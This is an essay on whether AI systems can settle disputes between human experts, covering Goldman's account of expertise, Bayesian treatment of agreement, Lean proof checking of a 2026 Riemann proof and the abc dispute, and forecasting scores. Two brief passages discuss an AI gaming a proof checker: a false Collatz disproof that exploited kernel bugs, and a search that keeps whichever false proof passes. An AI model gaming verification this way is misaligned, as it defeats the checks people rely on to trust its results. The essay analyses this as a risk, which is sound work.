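# Using AI to settle questions on which human experts disagree

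## Experts who disagree, and the idea of an AI that rules between them

Experts give conflicting answers to questions in every field of research. A patient whose two specialists disagree about an operation has to act on one opinion or the other, and usually lacks the training to tell which is right. Outsiders cannot solve this problem by studying each subject themselves, because people lack the time and often the capacity to become expert in more than a very small number of fields, as Levy (2024) observes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) traces the problem to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

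Advocates of a recent proposal want to build AI systems whose judgement on hard, disputed questions earns at least as much trust as that of the best human experts. The trust is supposed to come from a record that other people can check. They point out that many of the analysts whom people trust on strategy and policy work mainly from public information, which a machine can read too. The usual objection is that disputed questions have no agreed right answers to test the machine against. Advocates reply that most human experts have never passed such a test either. That is true, and it is a reason to trust human experts less, but it doesn't show that the machine deserves more trust.

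### Three roles for an AI system

Two doctors might disagree about whether a shadow on a patient's lung scan is cancer. An AI system could read the scan and answer the question itself. It could advise one of the doctors, for example by finding a study she had missed, and leave the decision to her. Or it could adjudicate, by examining the scan and both doctors' reasoning and ruling on which doctor is right, or how likely each is to be right.

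Adjudication is the hardest of these to score. To measure any system's accuracy, a tester needs a reference standard, which is a set of answers to mark it against. In many fields that standard is the verdict of an expert panel, which can be wrong. Suppose a panel is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A system that gets all 100 right will agree with the panel on 80 and so appear 80% accurate, while a system that gives the same answers as the panel, including its 20 mistakes, will score 100%.

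An adjudicator also works only on questions where experts disagree, and the experts' general reliability is a poor guide to how often they are right on them. When two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their success rates across all such questions add up to 100% and average 50%, however good both are on everything else.

### What makes someone an expert

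Goldman defines expertise by its connection to truth. An expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also hold a substantial body of truths, because if nearly everyone is badly mistaken about a subject, a person who avoids a few of the common errors is still not an expert. Finally, the expert must have the skills to reach true answers to new questions.

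He then separates the primary questions of a field from its secondary ones. Whether social media harms children is a primary question. Which studies exist, what they found and what prominent researchers make of them are secondary questions. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions can still count as an expert in a weaker sense, even if they are largely wrong about the primary ones. The distinction matters for AI because an adjudicator needs the strong kind of expertise, and a system that has read a whole literature might be able to describe every position in a dispute yet have no skill in judging which is correct.

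Goldman (2018) later preferred to define experts by what they can do for laypeople with their special knowledge or skill. The survey *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* objects to accounts that equate expertise with the ability to help laypeople understand, because some experts cannot teach and some good teachers are not experts. The 2001 definition is more useful for the question of who is right in a dispute.

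### A layperson facing two rivals

Scientists can compare a colleague's claims with their own views of the subject. Laypeople have no views that they trust enough to do this, and Goldman asks whether they can still have good reason to believe one expert over another. An AI that could adjudicate would be in the scientist's position, but the person deciding whether to believe it would still be a layperson, with three supposed experts to compare instead of two.

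Goldman lists five sources of evidence that such a person might use:

- the arguments that the two experts offer
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two by third parties, including credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Laypeople find it hard to use experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson cannot tell whether they are true. But if one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal in return, the listener has some sign of who knows more, even without being able to judge any of the rebuttals. Goldman considers this inference delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. The weakness of credentials is that they are another form of agreement, since established experts award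 them to trainees who have mastered the methods and facts that the establishment considers basic.

Information about experts' interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that runs through a whole discipline is much harder for an outsider to see, and it also makes experts' agreement and credentials less reliable as evidence.

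Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources, but someone who knows nothing about a field needs a way to tell whether an expert's past answers were right. He points out that a statement only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see the answer. Similarly, a person who could never have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can notice that it runs again. Someone who is repeatedly right before the answer becomes plain must have some knowledge that others lack, and if that person trains or vouches for others, those people gain some credibility too. But people often cannot check an expert's record, as when a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how two opposing witnesses have done in the past.

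Levy doubts that the list can help the layperson at all. He thinks that applying these criteria in the depth a real dispute requires takes expertise, which the layperson lacks. This is a strong objection to judging experts by their arguments, or by credentials from institutions the layperson knows nothing about. It is a weaker objection to judging them by a record of predictions whose outcomes everyone can see.

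### Why counting experts can mislead

Counting how many people agree isn't enough to show that a view is well supported, even though agreement looks like the easiest source of evidence to use. Goldman's counterexample is a guru with slavish followers who believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers give no more reason to accept the guru's view than the guru alone did.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, a person who receives the evidence should multiply the odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose the odds on a claim start even, and an expert who is right 80% of the time endorses it. The probability of that endorsement is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

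Now a second expert endorses the claim as well. Write H for the claim, X for the first expert's endorsement and Y for the second's. The ratio for both endorsements together is

[P(X given H) ÷ P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) ÷ P(Y given X and not-H)]

How much the second expert's agreement adds depends on the second bracket. Two experts have independent errors if, given the true answer, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. If the second expert is also right 80% of the time and her errors are independent of the first expert's, her bracket is again 0.8 ÷ 0.2, and the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If she just repeats the first expert, she is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false, so her bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

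Her agreement adds nothing if she is just as likely to agree with the first expert when he is wrong as when he is right, whether that likelihood is 100% or 40%. If she copies him half the time at random and otherwise judges for herself, her agreement adds some evidence, but less than a fully independent judgment would. The bracket is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6, and the odds come to 6 to 1.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose a leader and ten pure followers disagree with two independent experts, and each person is right 80% of the time. The followers add no evidence to the leader's opinion, so the group of eleven has a likelihood ratio of 4, while the two experts have a combined ratio of 16. The odds then favour the two experts by 4 to 1, provided the two camps' errors are independent of each other. Goldman similarly says he would not tell a layperson to side with creationists even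 if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, one may assume that experts' opinions are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third parties. David Coady's reply to Goldman, *When experts disagree* (2006), poses a stronger challenge. It accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless as additional evidence. A simple example supports Coady. Suppose a layperson thinks a leader is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The leader's word alone gives odds of 7 to 3 that a claim is correct. If a follower repeats whatever the leader says but would follow only a real expert, the odds rise to 9 to 1. The increase comes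 entirely from the follower's judgement of the leader, since she adds no judgement of her own about the subject.

When two equally good, independent experts contradict each other, their likelihood ratios of 4 and one quarter cancel, and the layperson is back at even odds. A third independent opinion of the same quality would move the odds to 4 to 1 for whichever side it supported. An AI could supply that opinion only if its errors were independent of the experts' errors. An AI that learned the subject from the experts' writings may make the same errors they do.

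### Five kinds of disagreement

Whether an AI could find the answer to a dispute depends on why the experts disagree. *Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) identified ten causes from a literature study and a small number of expert interviews. They include incompetence and vested interests, but also missing evidence, vague terms and the randomness of the world. *Even experts disagree over whether social media is bad for kids* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) applied the same ten causes to a current dispute, using articles in The Conversation as a stand-in for expert opinion. Five broader categories are enough for judging what an AI could settle.

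Some disagreement between experts is noise. A radiologist might read a scan on Monday, forget it, read it again on Friday and give a different answer. Two radiologists can differ because of the same random variation. In these cases there is a correct answer, and averaging many readings gets closer to it.

Experts sometimes disagree because one has seen data that another has not, such as papers in a journal that charges for access or results that a company keeps private. An AI could settle many such disputes by bringing the evidence together, though it cannot read results that a company withholds from everyone.

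Experts may disagree because they use different methods or starting assumptions. Researchers who compare heavy and light users of social media might conclude that it does harm, while colleagues who accept only experiments think nothing has been established. Sometimes later evidence shows which approach gets the right answer, and the dispute can then be settled. Without such evidence, an AI can work out what follows from each assumption, but if it gave a verdict, it would only be picking one of them. Deroover and colleagues note that scientists may choose a theory because it promises fruitful work, so an observer who overlooks this can overestimate how well they think it already explains things.

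Experts can disagree because they read the question differently. In an example from Deroover and colleagues, an expert who counts studies of alcohol in general as evidence about wine can reach a different conclusion from one who thinks wine and its drinkers are a special case. Some claims that seem to conflict could both be true, such as that coffee is bad for the heart and that it helps prevent diabetes. An AI could help a lot in these cases by separating the questions and answering each one.

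Some experts disagree because they hold different values. Two doctors might agree that an operation will add six months to a patient's life and cause considerable pain, but disagree about whether she should have it. More data would not settle their disagreement. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) says more generally that people can understand clear science and still disagree with its implications. An AI can separate the factual part of such a dispute from the part about values. Philosophers disagree about whether the part about values has a true answer, and if it does, there is no agreed way to check it.

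Real disputes usually mix several of these causes. Some also concern events that nobody can predict with certainty, so the best available answer is a probability. Laypeople are not good at telling the causes apart. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, surveyed Americans about scientific disputes over subjects such as dark matter, marijuana and sea-level rise. The causes people considered likely depended more on their attitudes and worldviews than on their knowledge and skills. An AI that correctly identified the causes of a dispute would be of some use even if it gave no ruling.

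### Whether disagreement undermines expertise

One argument holds that widespread disagreement means there are no experts to rule between. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn gave an early version in 1974, which *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement*, by Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, summarises as the claim that consensus is a necessary feature of expertise. On this view, experts who contradict each other must be incompetent or have ulterior motives.

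Einhorn's demand for consensus would disqualify experts who know far more than a person who guesses. Two experts who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will contradict each other on 32% of yes-or-no questions, because only the first will be right on 16% and only the second on another 16%.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath made a more careful argument about moral beliefs in 2008. She calls a belief controversial if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. She argues that controversial beliefs do not amount to knowledge, and that many of our moral beliefs on contested matters are controversial in this sense. Lackey gives the general form of the argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. If I think you are as likely to be right as I am, I have no good reason to prefer my belief to yours, and it would be irrational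 to cling to mine. If expertise requires knowledge, a field full of such disagreements has no experts on the disputed questions.

The 32% figure does not answer this version, because McGrath targets the disputed beliefs themselves, on which the two sides average 50%. But her definition of "controversial" requires more than disagreement. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* points out, and McGrath accepts, that opponents of slavery such as William Wilberforce could reasonably think themselves better placed to judge than the many people who denied their view. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that her key premise lacks adequate support and that there is good reason to think it false.

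Lackey describes two further replies. The first is that people who disagree about a field's primary questions often agree on the secondary ones, so they still have knowledge of those. The second is to drop the requirement of knowledge and count anyone who reliably gives true answers as an expert. For example, a very modest doctor might doubt her diagnoses too much to believe them and still nearly always be right. This reply suits AI rather well because it removes the need to decide whether an AI believes anything.

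Neither reply helps an outsider identify the experts. Lackey quotes McGrath's remark that this is easiest with "some kind of independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", and McGrath adds that morality has no such check. Lackey responds by treating experts as advisers, whose word an outsider weighs along with other evidence. But the outsider still has to decide how much weight to give an adviser's word, and an independent check is the most direct way to find out.

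It is therefore sensible to examine actual attempts in order of how well their answers can be checked, starting with the strongest check. Mathematics comes first, because a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms, does not depend on what mathematicians think of the result. Forecasts come next, since they can be checked once the event has happened or failed to happen. Readings of medical images are often checked only against other doctors' readings, and doctors disagree even about what good medical advice contains. The origin of COVID-19 is a single past event with no agreed answer. Experiments in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge are an exception to the order, since the experimenters usually know the right answer and hide it from the judge. They belong beside the COVID-19 dispute because they test the same procedure,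 argument before a judge, and allow the judge's mistakes to be counted. Arbitration comes last. An arbitrator's decision binds the parties, and often no later event will show whether it was correct.

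## Mathematics: the abc dispute and computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians often have to take each other's word that a proof is correct, even though a proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* points out that some research areas have fewer than a dozen specialists, and mathematicians from other areas can barely follow the summaries of their papers. When two of those specialists disagree about a proof, their colleagues may have to decide whom to trust without being able to judge the proof themselves.

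Computers can now answer some of these questions without relying on either specialist. In November 2026, volunteers used them to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, within a day of the proof's release. Computers have not settled the argument over the abc conjecture, which has divided mathematicians since 2012.

### What a proof checker does

Before a proof checker can test an argument against the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics, someone has to rewrite the argument in a formal language. Mathematicians call this formalization. Most of the cases below use Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to test whether software would work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mathlib is a large shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean.

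A textbook might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even as follows. A number is even if it is some whole number added to itself. If the two numbers are a + a and b + b, their sum is (a + a) + (b + b), which equals (a + b) + (a + b), again a whole number added to itself. A formal proof must also cite the rules of addition that justify regrouping the terms, and the checker applies those rules to confirm that they give the stated result. Someone who tried to prove that an even number plus an odd number is even would find no rule to justify the last step, and the checker would reject the attempt regardless of the author's reputation.

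A fairly small part of Lean, the kernel, does this checking. Other parts of Lean and AI models help people write proofs, but the kernel checks all of their output. If an AI produced 999 worthless attempts before a correct proof, that proof would be just as valid. A reader therefore doesn't have to rely on the author's credentials, interests or track record, as Goldman's layperson does. The reader still has to trust that the checker works properly and that the formal statement means what people think it means.

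### How volunteers checked the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below a given number without counting them. For example, a method of Gauss's gives about 78,627 primes below one million, when there are 78,498 (Datta 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis implies a tight limit on the size of such errors.

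The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that the extended function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof that a person could read. An outsider going by Goldman's list would have had reason to be suspicious, because Alpöge worked for the company whose product had found the proof, and the announcement came in the same week as the company's stock market debut.

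A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the proof. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out nine days earlier in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The first test is whether the formal statement is the right one. Buzzard illustrates the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His two-line Lean version looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that made a statement too easy would be worse, since an author could then prove something trivial and announce it as a breakthrough. Alpöge proved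 the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, so he could not choose his own wording. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that version a year earlier.

The second test is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all obtained the same export, a file containing the raw proof.

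Third, the code has to prove the statement that people think it proves. A library could display the correct statement in one place and prove something else under a similar name. Volunteers therefore wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. They used two independent tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem, and the hypothesis and theorem matched exactly.

The last test is whether the proof itself is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers on the export, including Lean's official kernel and checkers that other people wrote in other programming languages. They used the export because Lean source code can run other programs while it compiles, and Mint (2026) reports that this precaution kept any malicious code from interfering with the checks.

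Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of the tests. According to a Hong Kong news report, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he confirmed that the library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets authors add their own axioms, and anyone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can prove it in one line. The five theorems include a more general version of the hypothesis that covers the Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function.

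The accounts differ slightly on when the official kernel finished checking the export. The joint statement of 21 November lists it among the programs that had checked the export, but a Russian report on Sutherland's log, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), describes it as still working through the full export on 22 November. The two accounts may refer to different runs, since unwire.hk reports that all 175,187 modules of the library had passed the kernel. By 22 November other checkers had accepted the full export, including nanoda, an independent program by Chris Bailey, so the proof did not depend on the unfinished run.

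### Checking the statement takes experts

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for the first of Buzzard's tests, because experts had already examined the statement in Mathlib. Other formal proofs leave more for people to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, some of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 papers with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

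The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic structure. A reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions just to understand the statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable, because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But it is the kind of evidence people weigh in any other field, and it doesn't have the certainty of a checked proof.

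Verification can also be difficult for practical reasons. Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and the company says its model needed 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean (TechRadar, *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*). When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine. An ordinary outsider has no such machine and has to rely on the people who do. Those people can at least repeat each other's work exactly, as dozens did for the Riemann proof.

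### The false proof that passed two checkers

Like other programs, proof checkers have bugs, which can lead them to accept a wrong proof. According to the Collatz conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The disproof was wrong, but both Lean's official kernel and another checker, nanoda, accepted it.

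*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains how this happened. When the official kernel processed one complicated kind of definition, it dropped some parts before checking them, so it missed a malformed expression in one of those parts. Kiran Gopinathan showed that the flaw allowed a proof of a contradiction. This is the most serious kind of bug a checker can have, because in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the flaw.

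Nanoda did check the place that the official kernel skipped. But the copy of nanoda that had accepted the disproof was a week old and contained a different bug, which its developers had since fixed. The disproof put an expression that the old copy would wrongly accept where the official kernel would not check it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

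The logician Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported some such cases. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. These cases show that the two programs often have different bugs, but because they came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often a second checker would catch a false proof published in earnest.

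How much a second checker helps depends on where the false proofs come from. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, only one false proof in a million will get past both. That is very reassuring when the false proofs are honest mistakes by mathematicians, but less so when an AI system tries millions of variations and keeps whichever one passes, because the search will tend to find the false proofs that both checkers accept.

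Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory contains none. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, which guards against faults in the software that runs Lean itself. Both accepted the Riemann proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under heavy supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. Claude also helped to find the Riemann proof, so con-leche is not a fully independent check on it. The official kernel and nanoda have other authors. A false proof could get past all of these programs only by exploiting a separate flaw in most of them, which is possible but very unlikely, because many people had searched for such flaws only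 months earlier. Ordinary refereeing has a worse record, and Xena notes that three of the OpenAI papers without Lean code had to be retracted within about a month because of a sign error.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Mathematicians can be almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they are only beginning to learn why. Alpöge wrote that he was "presenting the world with a complete argument before having mastered" much of the surrounding mathematics, Mint reports. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and he pointed out that no human fully understood it yet.

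The code does little to help a reader understand the proof. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote in a post that Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes. He also explained that a figure of 250,000 pages, which many newspapers had repeated, was a joke. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft guide to the proof's methods, and Datta reports that an unnamed team cut the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000. If that claim holds up, nearly all of the original code was unnecessary. Early reviewers say that a central idea is to carry over to the whole numbers some methods from the proof of the Weil conjectures, a set of results about equations in finite number systems.

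The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026 described the proof as formally verified and predicted an "undoubtedly arduous" journey to rigorous human understanding. It added that the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. A committee accepted a result by OpenAI on the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven, without claiming to understand the full written proof. The update does not mention that result.

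Mathematicians had studied Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades before Anthropic formalized it. Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies the published 1995 exposition that the formal version follows. The computer check made experts slightly more certain of a result they already believed and could explain.

Whether the lack of an explanation matters depends on what someone wants the answer for. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. A programmer who uses Miller's test now has that guarantee and doesn't need to know why the hypothesis holds. A mathematician who hopes to use the same ideas on another problem has gained much less so far. A checked proof is enough if the task is just to settle who is right, and this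 makes mathematics unusual. In a field with no proof checker, an expert's explanation is often the main thing others can examine, so a correct answer without an explanation would be much harder to accept.

### What the abc dispute is about

The abc conjecture is about sums of the form a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. It compares c with d, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330. For 1 + 8 = 9, however, the only primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6 and c is larger.

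There are infinitely many such exceptions. For example, the sums 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81 and 1 + 728 = 729 continue with higher powers of 9, and c is larger than d in every one. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than d. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) states it more precisely: for any number ε above zero, only finitely many such sums have c greater than d raised to the power 1 + ε.

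This would have major consequences for number theory. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z have no common factor and n is at least 4. The primes dividing the three powers are the primes dividing x, y and z, so d is at most x × y × z, which is less than z³. So zⁿ is greater than d to the power n/3, which is at least d to the power 4/3. By the abc conjecture with ε = 1/3, this can happen only finitely many times. A few lines of algebra would thus show that Fermat's Last Theorem has at most finitely many counterexamples for exponents of 4 or more, which mathematicians otherwise know only from Wiles's long proof.

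In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed to have proved the abc conjecture using his own theory, which he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. Few people could follow it. In November O'Neil argued that Mochizuki had not proved anything yet, because a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and convincing them is the author's job. In 2018 Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt reported finding a serious flaw in the proof. Mochizuki rejected their objection, and in 2021 the journal of his own research institute published his papers. Most of the field still regards the conjecture as open and the theory as faulty, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*.

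That majority is weaker evidence than it looks, because very few mathematicians have worked through the papers. Many of the rest rely on Scholze and Stix, so their agreement adds little to those two opinions. Likewise, the agreement of supporters who learned the theory from Mochizuki adds little to his.

### The step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

The disagreement centres on one step in the third of Mochizuki's four papers, where he derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. The corollary is an inequality, and his proof of the abc conjecture depends on it. Very roughly, he calculates the size of a mathematical object in two ways. The first gives a definite number. The second blurs the object into a range of possible outputs and gives an upper limit on the size of that range. If the original object is one of the possible outputs, and both calculations measure size on the same scale, then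 the definite number cannot be greater than the limit.

By analogy, suppose a woman weighs a parcel and her scale reads q. A worker at a depot finds that no parcel in a certain van reads more than t on the depot's scale. If her parcel is in the van and both scales use kilograms, then q is at most t. If the depot's scale uses another unit, or nobody can show that her parcel is in the van, we can't conclude anything about how q and t compare.

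Scholze and Stix think that the scales do not match. Mochizuki's theory uses many copies of the same structures. They argue that if one consistently tracks how the copies correspond, extra factors appear in the comparison, and allowing for them leaves an inequality too weak to be useful. Mochizuki replies that they have merged copies that must stay separate in his theory, and so have refuted a simplified theory of their own. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, agrees with Scholze and Stix that Mochizuki's papers do not establish the step as written, but says that he can supply what is missing with his own construction. Neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts Joshi's argument.

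### Attempts to settle it with a proof checker

Formalization looks like the obvious way to settle the dispute, and Scholze has used it on his own work. According to Spektrum, in 2020 he asked the formalization community to check one of his proofs, which nobody else knew the area well enough to referee, and half a year later he learned that it was correct.

Mochizuki released skeletal Lean code for his theory in April 2026. Such a skeleton sets out the main claims of an argument and how they fit together, but leaves proofs to be filled in later. It can be useful, but it needs careful reading, because a checker can approve a statement of the form "if A, then B" without anyone having proved A. If someone wrote the disputed comparison of sizes into the code as an assumption and derived Corollary 3.12 from it, Lean would accept the derivation. Scholze and Stix could accept it too, since they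 deny the assumption, not that the corollary would follow from it.

The largest independent attempt at computer verification is Project LANA, at ZEN University in Japan, which began full-scale work in September 2024. In its interim report of July 2026, the project suspended judgement on whether Mochizuki had proved the conjecture. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises the report. Many of the project's members could not follow the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. They could not see why the two calculations of size are equivalent, which Mochizuki says is obvious, or how he matches one of the procedure's several possible outputs with the original object.

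Project members said there might be a real gap, or that they might not yet understand the theory deeply enough. The report is only modest evidence against Mochizuki, because readers would probably get stuck here if the step were wrong but might also get stuck if it were right and badly explained. It is somewhat stronger evidence because the project is not hostile to him. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, has written a popular book about the theory, and its members remain in dialogue with Mochizuki.

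### Why the checker has not ended the dispute

A proof checker needs a formal text, and nobody has produced a complete one for this argument. An AI system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so the amount of work is no longer the main obstacle. But that system worked from an exposition whose meaning experts agreed on. Anyone who formalizes Corollary 3.12 has to decide what Mochizuki's copies are and when two of them count as the same, which is what the experts disagree about. If an AI wrote a version in which the step failed, Mochizuki could reply that it was about the wrong theory, as he already says of Scholze and Stix's argument. Lean could not settle that objection, because it cannot check whether a formalization matches what Mochizuki meant.

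If someone formalized Mochizuki's argument all the way from the axioms to the abc conjecture, however, critics could not object that the intermediate definitions were unfaithful to his papers. The conjecture is easy to state formally, since it involves only whole numbers, primes and powers, and the formal proof would establish it whatever those definitions were. Computer checking could therefore vindicate Mochizuki far more easily than refute him. If he is wrong, the likely result is a series of failed attempts, each of which his supporters can blame on the translation. Those failures would still count against him, and more heavily as AI systems get better at repairing incomplete arguments, but they would never amount to a disproof.

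LANA plans to state the remaining points more precisely until someone can translate them into Lean. An AI system could help by writing each side's reading of the step as a separate formal theory and showing what follows from each. The mathematicians would then have to say which version they accept, which would make misunderstandings less likely. An AI might also find a completely different proof of the abc conjecture, as Claude did for the Riemann hypothesis. That would establish that the conjecture is true without settling whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

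## Forecasting: a record on questions that get answered

Suppose two economists disagree about whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. A proof checker can't settle this, but the bank's decision will. An AI system that forecasts many such events builds up a track record, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence a layperson can have about an expert.

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were doing about as well as the best human ones. It is much less clear whether this record is a reason to trust an AI's verdict on a dispute that no later event will settle.

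### How forecasts are scored

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one event it is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecaster's probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25. The overall score is the average across all questions.

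*ForecastBench* (2024) points out that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really think. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but announces p. She should expect a score, where lower is better, of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her announcement affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q.

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Calibration alone doesn't take much skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who is also perfectly calibrated, but says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, scores 0.09. Her forecasts are far more useful because they distinguish days when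 rain is likely from days when it isn't.

Poor calibration is also fairly easy to correct. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of tests by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that adjusting AI systems' probabilities afterwards with a simple formula, which adds no information about particular events, improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

### Superforecasters and market prices on ForecastBench

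The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from databases of things like share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

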